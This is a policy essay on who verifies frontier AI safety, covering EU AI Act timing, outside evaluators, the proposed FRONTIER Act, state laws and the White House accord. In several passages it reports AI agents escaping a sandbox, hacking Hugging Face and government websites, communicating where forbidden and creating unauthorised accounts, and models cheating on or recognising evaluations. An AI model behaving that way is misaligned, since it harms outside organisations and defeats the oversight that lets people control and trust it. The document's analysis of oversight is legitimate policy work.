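High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Duties for most high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that the Council of the EU approved amendments to the Act on 29 June. The amendments moved the start date to December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

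The amendments seem to have changed the timetable more than the division of labour. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) says that they keep the law's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real.

The European Commission can already evaluate makers' models, restrict access to them and fine the makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For now, the EU has binding rules for model makers, while most companies that build high-risk systems are still waiting for theirs. In the game, regulating only the maker doesn't backfire.

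The division of duties becomes more of a concern in December 2027, because model makers and the companies that sell finished systems are responsible for different risks. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models concentrates on dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Whether a model ranks women's job applications below men's is mainly the responsibility of the company that sells the recruitment software. That company will have to meet a standard for the finished system, while the model maker's main duty on this point will be to supply information. If the standard is weaker than what companies already do, this is the arrangement that Laufer and colleagues warn about. If it is stronger, the software company may bear most of the cost.

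Information from the model maker may not be enough to meet the standard, either. The software company can measure whether its product treats men and women differently, but may not be able to tell whether the model's training or the company's own changes caused the difference. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The organisation using the system would remain primarily responsible, but regulators would also recognise suppliers' part in creating the risk.

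A second gap appears when an organisation changes a system's purpose. Mills notes that deployers take on a provider's duties if they sell a system under their own brand, modify it substantially or put it to a high-risk use. An employer who starts sorting job applications with a general-purpose chatbot could therefore become a provider without realising it. The chatbot's supplier would normally have to cooperate and hand over information, but the Act exempts suppliers that have clearly said their system must not become a high-risk one.

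One sentence in the terms of use could then lead the supplier and the employer each to believe the other is responsible, so that neither tests how the chatbot treats applicants. The supplier has ruled out this use, so it sees no need to test for it. The employer knows that a regulator can impose large fines on the supplier, so it assumes the product is fit for ordinary office work.

The delay gives researchers time to measure how much model makers test for bias before December 2027 and compare it with what they do afterwards. Testing for risks that the new duties don't cover would serve as a control for other changes. If model makers cut back only on the tests that downstream companies had just become responsible for, that would be much better evidence that they rely on those companies than interviews with engineers.

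## Developers and outside evaluators: what a completed test is taken to prove

A deployer that can't inspect a model can look for someone who has. Outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Boards, customers and officials often have no other independent information about a model, so they may rely heavily on the fact that a test took place. How much they can rely on it depends on the terms of the test, which the evaluator rarely sets.

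### The terms of an evaluation

Evaluators normally need developers' consent to test a model before release. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says that, as a result, "you have to stay on their good side." Chan thinks this dependence leads to both short testing windows and limited access.

Several testers may have to share one connection to the model, and they can reach its cap on requests before they finish. The METR and Redwood Research review at OpenAI had much better terms. Wijk and colleagues worked on the company's premises and took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and unusually high usage limits.

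The review covered a fixed set of seven questions. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Where it did so, the two sides looked for wording that would tell readers what was missing. The published review opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers learn whether the gaps matter, but they can't see how the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their text in response to OpenAI's comments.

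### Less time and fewer attempts

Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, as companies race to bring new models to market. A short evaluation, like the small trial of clinical notes, can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 long tasks, on average. An evaluator who can run 3,000 tasks has a 95% chance of seeing it, but one who can run only 300 has a 26% chance. If neither sees it, both can truthfully report that they observed no dangerous behaviour, although the second has learned very little.

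More attempts won't help if the model behaves differently under test. Chan says that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to recognise them.

Good tests are also becoming expensive. A customer asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market, where the Russian and North Korean governments are among the bidders. At those prices, buying 50 flaws for a test would cost $2.5 million to $5 million.

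The usual evaluation just before release may also come too late to prevent harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

These problems don't count as structural complacency. An evaluator who runs only 300 tasks because the developer's cap allows no more has not left the rest to another layer, so the case doesn't meet the first part of the three-part test. The danger is that other layers rely on the evaluator without knowing about the cap.

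Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the power to verify what the companies claim (Ziosi, 2026). *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi's Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Until it does, the state will have limited capacity to check the companies' claims.

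### From a narrow finding to general approval

An evaluator might spend five days testing whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and find that it gives no significant help. The evaluator's report lists the questions, the time limit and the version of the model. In its documentation, the developer shortens this to "external experts tested the model for biological risks". This becomes "external testing complete" on a slide for the board, and a tick next to "independently tested" on a hospital's purchasing form. Nobody has lied, but the hospital is now reassured about things the evaluator didn't test.

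Evaluators try to prevent a completed test from being taken as proof that a system is safe. When the British government set up the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, it said that the institute's evaluations weren't meant to designate any system as "safe" and that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions. A year later, the institute and its American counterpart published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited.

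A board that reads "tested by the AI Security Institute" as government approval is relying on a judgment the institute has explicitly declined to make. The institute's disclaimer helps only readers who see it, and a summary can easily leave it out.

Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. A reader might still assume that they had confirmed the report, because it drew partly on their work.

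The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest, but that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote it, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside tests could become "a checkbox exercise" without a way to report failed checks to the people affected, a duty to fix what the tests find and clearly assigned responsibilities.

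### Credit ratings before 2008

Investors in American mortgage securities once relied on outside checks in much the same way. Each security bundled thousands of home loans that a buyer couldn't realistically inspect, so buyers used ratings from Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. The bank that assembled the security chose and paid the agency. The bank could go to a competitor if it expected a better rating there, and an agency usually earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating. The agencies generally relied on the bank's loan data without verifying it.

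The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The Commission blamed pressure from the banks that paid for ratings, flawed computer models and a lack of resources. Even an independent agency using the same models would have made many of the same mistakes.

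According to the Commission, investors relied on the ratings "often blindly". Regulators also wrote the ratings into their rules. Under a 2001 rule, a bank typically had to hold $4 of its own capital against every $100 of home loans, but only $1.60 against every $100 of top-rated securities backed by such loans. This rule meets all three parts of the test because the regulators could have based the requirement on their own assessment of the loans, they expected the agencies to judge the risk, and they required less capital for that reason.

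The comparison with AI evaluators is imperfect. METR took no fee from OpenAI, so any pressure on it came through access rather than money. Credit ratings also covered thousands of similar products, and defaults eventually showed which ratings were wrong. If a safety evaluation misses a rare but catastrophic flaw, it may be years before anyone finds out.

### Whether an AI evaluation has made anyone do less

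No comparable decision about an AI model has come to light. Evidence of one might be board minutes showing that directors dropped a question because METR had tested the model, a hospital's record of deciding to skip its own trial, or an official's note closing an inquiry after a clean evaluation. Companies and public bodies rarely publish such documents, so their absence is weak evidence either way. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. Those records would also help show whether such decisions are being made.

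Bad news about one company's model can make another company check more. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, which nobody had noticed at the time (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*). Complacency is more likely after a clean result, because nobody has a reason to look again.

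The evidence points to a risk of misplaced reliance on AI evaluations but does not yet show a case of it. The mortgage rule shows that reliance can be much easier to document once it is written into law, and several proposals would do something similar for AI.

### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance, developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which governments license private organisations to oversee companies. The companies pay for the oversight, while the government sets the outcomes and holds the organisations to them. In AI policy, these overseers are usually called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Supporters argue that officials understand frontier models less well than developers do and that fixed rules soon go out of date, whereas competing verifiers can keep improving their methods.

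Freedman and Hadfield add that the public knows about this year's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. They point out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted model legislation for IVOs, so he is an advocate as well as an expert.

The most ambitious version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill with two separate outside checks.

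| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Main question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Do the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level? |
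| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who hires the checker | The developer | The developer, from a pool of licensed IVOs |
| Who gets the full report first | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department, at the same time |

The bill would fix several weaknesses of voluntary evaluation. An IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff, and its report would have to describe any significant limits on what it could see. If the IVO decided an earlier clean finding was no longer valid, for instance because the model had changed, it would have to report that within seven days. Public versions could still contain redactions, but the developer would have to justify them.

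A favourable report would still be easy to misread. The bill calls risk mitigation "acceptable" if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass while remaining quite dangerous. Catastrophic risk covers only certain events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A hospital might therefore learn nothing from the report about whether a model leaves drug allergies out of its summaries.

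The IVO couldn't stop a model, either. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it was responding to the recommendations, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The bill leaves the question of when corrective action is compulsory to later regulations. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

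The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent verification or incident reporting. The clause targets laws such as SB 53. If the bill passed, states would lose the power to act on a weak verifier, so their inaction wouldn't be complacency. Congress would have removed state regulation as a safety layer on the assumption that another layer would work.

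LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and it listed no further action as of early September. On 15 September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported parts of the bill. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Even if a bill like this became law, officials would have six months to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO.

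### Who should choose the referee

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) objects to letting developers choose and pay the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that certify them. Its essay, first published in AI Frontiers as *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that this gives IVOs a financial reason to go easy on their clients. LawAI would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a risk would have to pay for some of the damage with its own capital.

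The bill partly addresses the first point. It would bar a developer from making the compliance auditor's payment depend on the result, which was a known problem with credit ratings. It leaves conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Commerce Department, which could also order a second assessment to check the first. Congress would get a yearly report on how independent the verifiers were.

None of this stops a developer from hiring a more lenient IVO next time. Very few companies spend $10 billion on AI in three years, so losing one client could cost an IVO much of its income.

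Fathom relies on the government's power to revoke an IVO's licence if its work is inadequate. That is a serious threat to an organisation with no other business, but it works best when mistakes are discovered quickly. A lenient IVO might keep its licence for years simply because no catastrophe happened. The bill also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, a small evaluator might refuse the work because a single claim could bankrupt it, but this protection also removes one reason for an IVO to be careful.

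Supporters of IVOs have a stronger reply on insurance. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk, so an insurance market would need independent verification. On this view, LawAI's remedy depends on the verification it is supposed to replace. However, insurers could hire evaluators directly, and those evaluators would have less reason to please the developer.

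The financial crisis is also a warning about insurance. AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, had its own money at stake when it sold protection against losses on highly rated mortgage securities. It still badly misjudged the risk, and the US government committed more than $180 billion to rescue it. An insurer's incentive to judge risk carefully is weakest for the largest disasters, because it can't lose more than it has.

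A third option is to let developers pay but have someone else choose the verifier. After the crisis, Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which an independent board would assign agencies to rate complex securities. The commission never adopted one, so the United States has no record of how well such a system works. For AI, the Commerce Department could assign IVOs to developers and collect the fees. Verifiers would then have no reason to be lenient to win clients, but they would still need the developers' cooperation and might hope to work for them later.

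The states are trying milder versions. LawAI reports that Connecticut has created a pilot that lets the state approve up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. California's SB 813, which would have offered a liability shield, failed this session, and Virginia has ordered a study. A New York Assembly bill, posted on the State Senate website, also describes a verifier that the developer engages. Connecticut's law comes closest to the old capital rule, because courts would demand less of a company that had passed an outside check. That is a sensible reward for safety if the check is good, but if it is poor, the law will also have weakened the protection that courts provide.

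### An industry standards body

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It is modelled on FINRA, which polices American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, but the companies' body would have no government supervisor. In July, the Trump administration was considering a similar independent regulator for AI, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The companies had also wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

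In late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch an AI safety organization by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The fullest account of its tasks comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The organization would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Its enforcement powers were still unclear.

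A shared standard could help evaluators considerably. If the body required every member to give testers three weeks and adequate access, no company would gain a head start by offering three days. It could also require developers to publish an evaluator's limitations next to the result. But the companies would be helping to decide who was qualified to audit them, so LawAI's objection would apply to the body itself. The working group has also considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser, although it may not have approached everyone on its list. Her expertise would be valuable, but her appointment would closely tie METR to a body created by companies it evaluates.

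Meta and many open-model developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised President Trump against the idea. Some people in the industry worry that the body could hinder competitors, especially open-model developers.

The working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some frontier models, but some members of the group doubt that the center has the resources to keep up. They want to add tests to the government's existing work, but 李 reports that nobody has settled how the two bodies would divide the testing. If both start without a written agreement on who tests what, one could see a clean result from the other and skip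 a test that neither has run.

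## Companies and governments: each waiting for the other to act

Governments depend on AI companies to write safety frameworks, run most of the tests and report what goes wrong. The companies say none of them can safely slow down alone, and only a government can hold every competitor to the same limit. Both positions are reasonable, but together they give each side a reason to wait.

The companies have asked for rules several times. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that in late September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader. But the companies were also planning a standards body, and OpenAI's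 Sam Altman had told employees that the developers would have to create it without the government.

Governments can wait a long time for a company to report an incident. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. It told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found that OpenAI's agents had also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI had missed those intrusions, so a duty to disclose would have helped only in the Australian case.

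### What the state laws require

California passed the first state law on frontier models, SB 53, in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed their own. New York's governor had the state's law rewritten to follow California's closely, so the two are easy to compare.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
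| Who receives incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protection for staff who work on serious risks | General employment law |

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. In California, these companies must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law requires a company to explain how it sets its danger thresholds but doesn't set any itself. It also creates no new liability for harm that AI causes, as Singhal (2026) points out in *The Conscience Fallacy*.

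California bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and brief their directors on its reports every quarter. The OpenAI team that saw the message board in late May could have used such a channel, but a quarterly briefing had only about an even chance of happening before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

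The protection doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell. An employee who takes a concern to METR because METR is already investigating the problem may therefore have less protection than one who takes it to a manager.

### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted?

Bailey (2026) says in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that the incident would not have triggered reporting under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. He gives no legal reasoning, and he wrote in July, before OpenAI published its account of the message board.

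California's definition of a "critical safety incident" supports him on most points. One category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as the FRONTIER Act. Two others cover stolen model weights and loss of control, but only if somebody dies or is injured. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI lost control of its agents, so the loss-of-control category doesn't cover that incident.

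The fourth category is less clear. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages where they weren't supposed to communicate and set up an unauthorised account. A lawyer for the state could call that deception. A lawyer for OpenAI could answer that getting past a barrier isn't the same as lying about it, and that the decoy activity Hugging Face described was aimed at Hugging Face, not at OpenAI. They could also disagree about whether the episode increased catastrophic risk or only revealed a risk that already existed.

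The law exempts deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this exemption probably wouldn't help OpenAI much. The evaluation was meant to test how well the models could hack, not whether they would deceive the people running it.

Bailey is probably right about the categories that depend on harm, but the deception category is open to argument. The company is the first to judge whether that category applies, because it decides whether to file a report.

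The date on which an incident becomes reportable matters just as much. If OpenAI's duty to report had begun on 20 July, when it realised that its agents were probably the attackers, California's deadline would have been 4 August, three weeks after the attack. If it had begun with the alert on 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, during the attack. Only a deadline counted from the observations of 26 May would have fallen before the attack, on 10 June. A law that requires reports only after injuries will rarely capture such early warnings, but if companies had to report every odd result, a small office could receive so many reports that its staff might miss the important ones.

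Other laws may still apply. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes a class action that accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and argues that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence. The lawsuit could make OpenAI pay for the attack, but a court case comes too late to prevent one.

### The White House accord

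The federal government has preferred voluntary agreements. In early August, the White House met the main AI companies to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the meeting produced a voluntary framework. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a broader commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

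The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
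3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Görgen notes that no public authority receives the reports. The accord contains no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". The accord says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but not what would have to happen first.

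OpenAI already had a committee like the one in the fourth layer, and there is no public sign that the committee heard about the message board in time. The accord doesn't specify how quickly reports must reach the committee or what the committee must do about a bad one. It also leaves the last check inside the company, so if an auditor finds a serious fault and the directors decide to accept it, nobody outside has a right to know.

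Defenders of the agreement make a practical case. Trump argued that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily, and said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the agreement "a start", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Six rivals also signed up in one day to practices that Congress had not managed to require. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that consensus on legislation was "elusive" and that technical progress had overtaken earlier proposals.

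Not every supporter seems to regard the accord as a first step. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts Amodei's caution with the response of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord could provide the text for a later law if officials share Amodei's view, but it could reduce the pressure for anything stronger if they share Sacks's.

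The first test of the promise to work with outside evaluators came two days later, when OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the dismissals as proof that self-policing fails. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. The dispute is unresolved, and Koch and his two co-writers aren't neutral, because they help AI whistleblowers. Whoever is right, the accord doesn't cover the dispute, because it calls for an independent evaluator but not for rules on what employees may tell one.

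In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members would include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force gives the government senior officials to call when something goes wrong, which the accord did not.

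### Why nobody paused in September

Two weeks before the accord, the companies had seemed ready to go much further. Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, endorsed a potential pause in AI development. The endorsements came just after a series of hacking incidents and startling demonstrations of what new models could do. Amodei had published an essay that Saturday proposing new regulation. Share prices dipped around the world on Monday, but no pause followed.

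Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, attributes this mainly to distrust of the companies. Anthropic was warning that AI might destroy humanity while preparing to raise $100 billion from investors. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley said that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could lock in their lead. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, thought that Amodei was sincere but that his proposals would also benefit his business.

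A pause also needs an evaluator that competitors trust to verify it, because a company that distrusts the evaluator has little reason to stop first. Anthropic had suggested METR as a possible outside evaluator, but sceptics pointed to financial and personal ties between the two organisations.

China was a further obstacle. Few people expected Chinese developers to join a voluntary pause, so controls might have led to restrictions on Chinese models. Many American businesses would have objected to those restrictions because they use Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to adapt.

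These reasons have little to do with complacency. A company that will pause only if its rivals do is afraid that they will carry on. Anthropic had this fear when it dropped its pledge to pause. The endorsement was also conditional from the start, because supporting a *potential* pause commits nobody to a date. A government could have helped by setting one date for everyone and sending inspectors, but the administration suspected the request was an attempt to gain control of the market.

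A company could still have delayed one of its own models without waiting for anyone else. It would have lost some of its lead, and other companies' models would have been no safer, but the delay would have reduced the risk from its own model, which is the part of the problem it controls.

### Lowering safeguards because a rival has

Some safety frameworks let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines the reasoning behind these clauses. Companies increasingly measure marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to the danger that would exist without it. If a rival's model already gives anyone the same dangerous help, a second model may add very little risk.

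OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a clause of this kind. Under it, the company would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but the first is hard to meet because, as GovAI points out, a company can't easily measure what a competitor's model can do or be sure that the competitor's safeguards are weaker.

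Such mistakes can spread. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a rival has weaker safeguards. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one developer relaxes its safeguards for no good reason. The others can then point to a competitor whose safeguards really are weaker. GovAI warns that standards could fall suddenly in this way, or through small steps whose combined effect nobody notices.

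The reasoning also depends on the type of harm. It is most plausible for a determined criminal, who needs only one unprotected model. It works badly for accidents, which GovAI expects to increase with the number of users. Suppose two companies' chatbots each hold 100 million conversations a day and give dangerous health advice in one conversation per million, for a total of 200 dangerous answers a day. If one company lets its rate rise to ten per million, the total becomes 1,100. If the other then does the same because its rival already has, it adds 900 more, as many as the first company added, and the total becomes 2,000.

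A company that relaxes its safeguards under such a clause is in a race to the bottom. It does not meet the second part of the three-part test, because it does less when it thinks its rival is *not* protecting people. A safety board that has seen a rival's weak model will have evidence for relaxing safeguards, so the decision may be harder to challenge than ordinary neglect.

### When companies write the standard

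Companies' own rules are more detailed than most public ones. In the first half of 2026, an independent writer scored 21 AI governance instruments, including laws, international declarations and company frameworks, on how well they covered 29 kinds of risk. A score of 0 meant the instrument did not mention the risk, 1 that it only mentioned it, 2 that it contained specific provisions and 3 that it also had a means of enforcement. The average was 0.64. When the writer grouped the risks into eight areas, 58% of the instrument-area pairs were "not addressed" and only 2% were enforceable.

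Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy averaged 2.3 on keeping AI under human control, compared with 1.3 for the European Union's AI Act. On economic risks such as lost jobs, Anthropic's policy scored 0.3 and Google DeepMind's framework scored 0. The writer concludes that company frameworks create a false sense of coverage because they are strongest on the technical risks that people talk about most.

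The conclusion is plausible, but the numbers are not very reliable. One person chose the instruments and assigned the scores. The scale gives a well-drafted provision and a clumsy one the same score. Averaging also penalises an instrument for ignoring risks it was never meant to cover, although one good law on a given risk could be worth more than twenty declarations. The figures for Anthropic are also inconsistent. Its average is above 2, which requires at least one score of 3, yet the paper reports that no company framework scored 3 on anything. The safest and least surprising finding is that very few of these instruments can force anyone to comply.

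Singhal objects that developers decide what counts as safe, a more basic problem than weak enforcement. The international standard he uses defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. Security means enforcing a policy that its owner has written. Singhal classes safety frameworks as security because the developer chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. A company could follow its framework exactly while the system as a whole, including the people who deploy and use it, remained dangerous.

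On this account, a law like California's makes the problem worse because it turns a company's own definition of safety into a legal document. It also directs attention to what the model did. Singhal notes that the deception category mentions the model, the developer and the evaluation, but not whoever deployed the model or gave it a goal. He wants incident reports to record who made the decisions as well as what the model did. OpenAI would then have had to explain why the on-call staff advised on 27 June that the evaluation could continue.

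Singhal concedes that frameworks already cover deployment and assign duties to people inside the company, but he replies that the company still judges its own work. He also says that his argument is about definitions and leaves open how well the safeguards work, which limits what it can show about complacency. A legislature that adopts a company's standard may have abandoned its own judgment, or it may have compared the standard with the alternatives and found it good.

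His remedy would shift some of the burden back. A developer that kept its methods secret would have to prove that its model had not caused a reported harm, while one that registered its practices with a public authority would be assessed against a recognised standard. But proving that a model did not cause something can be impossible, so this rule might punish some innocent companies.

### Boeing and the FAA

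Aviation regulators have long relied on the companies they regulate. At the time of the 737 MAX, around 1,500 people at Boeing did certification work on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered it on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

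A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators found that the FAA knew about MCAS, but that Boeing had described it in fragments to separate groups, which made its significance hard to see. The FAA also handed more of the work to Boeing as certification went on. A congressional investigation later cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees acting for the FAA reported undue pressure.

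The FAA could have kept any part of the certification work, which strengthens the case that its reliance on Boeing meets the three-part test. But reliance is only part of the explanation, because Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

The case for delegation is also strong. Manufacturers employ the people who understand a new design best, and can pay them more than a government can. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told Congress that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department reviewed the system after the crashes and supported keeping it. American airlines had an excellent safety record during the same years, although good pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers also contributed.

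Congress kept delegation but tightened it. A 2020 law required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and limited what the agency could delegate before examining the critical parts of a design. In 2019, the FAA had taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. It let Boeing resume some of that work in September 2025.

AI companies have much more freedom than Boeing had. Boeing's employees applied the government's standards, Boeing couldn't sell the aircraft without the government's approval, and the FAA could withdraw the delegation. A frontier developer in the United States mostly applies standards it wrote itself, and it needs no federal approval to release a model. The staffing problem is the same, though. If 45 people couldn't keep track of the work of 1,500 at one manufacturer, a small state office that receives incident reports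 from every frontier developer will have to choose very carefully what to read.

### Reliance or deliberate restraint

A regulator that holds back because it expects companies to keep their models safe is relying on them. A regulator may also hold back because it thinks rules would do more harm than good, which is deliberate restraint. Both can produce the same policy, but if officials found out that the companies had stopped checking their models, reliance should end, while deliberate restraint could continue.

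The White House looks closer to restraint. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and has promised not to "stifle" the technology. By 29 September, he knew about the Hugging Face attack and the intrusions into government websites, and he responded with an agreement that asked the companies to police themselves. He praised their "tremendous self-policing", which suggests he expects them to do it, so the second part of the test is partly met. But he seems to have other reasons for opposing new rules as well, and there is no sign that he would have supported a strict law if he had trusted the companies less.

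Congress is harder to judge because its members want different things. Some may think the companies are doing enough, others fear slowing the country down, and others want strict rules but lack the votes to pass them, whatever they expect anyone else to do. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act shows that at least some members were unwilling to leave the matter to the companies.

California is a more likely case of a government relying on companies, because SB 53 is built around the companies' own frameworks. But politics explains part of the result. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. SB 53 was a lighter law that could pass. Legislators may have expected the companies to fill its gaps, but they might have left the same gaps without that expectation.

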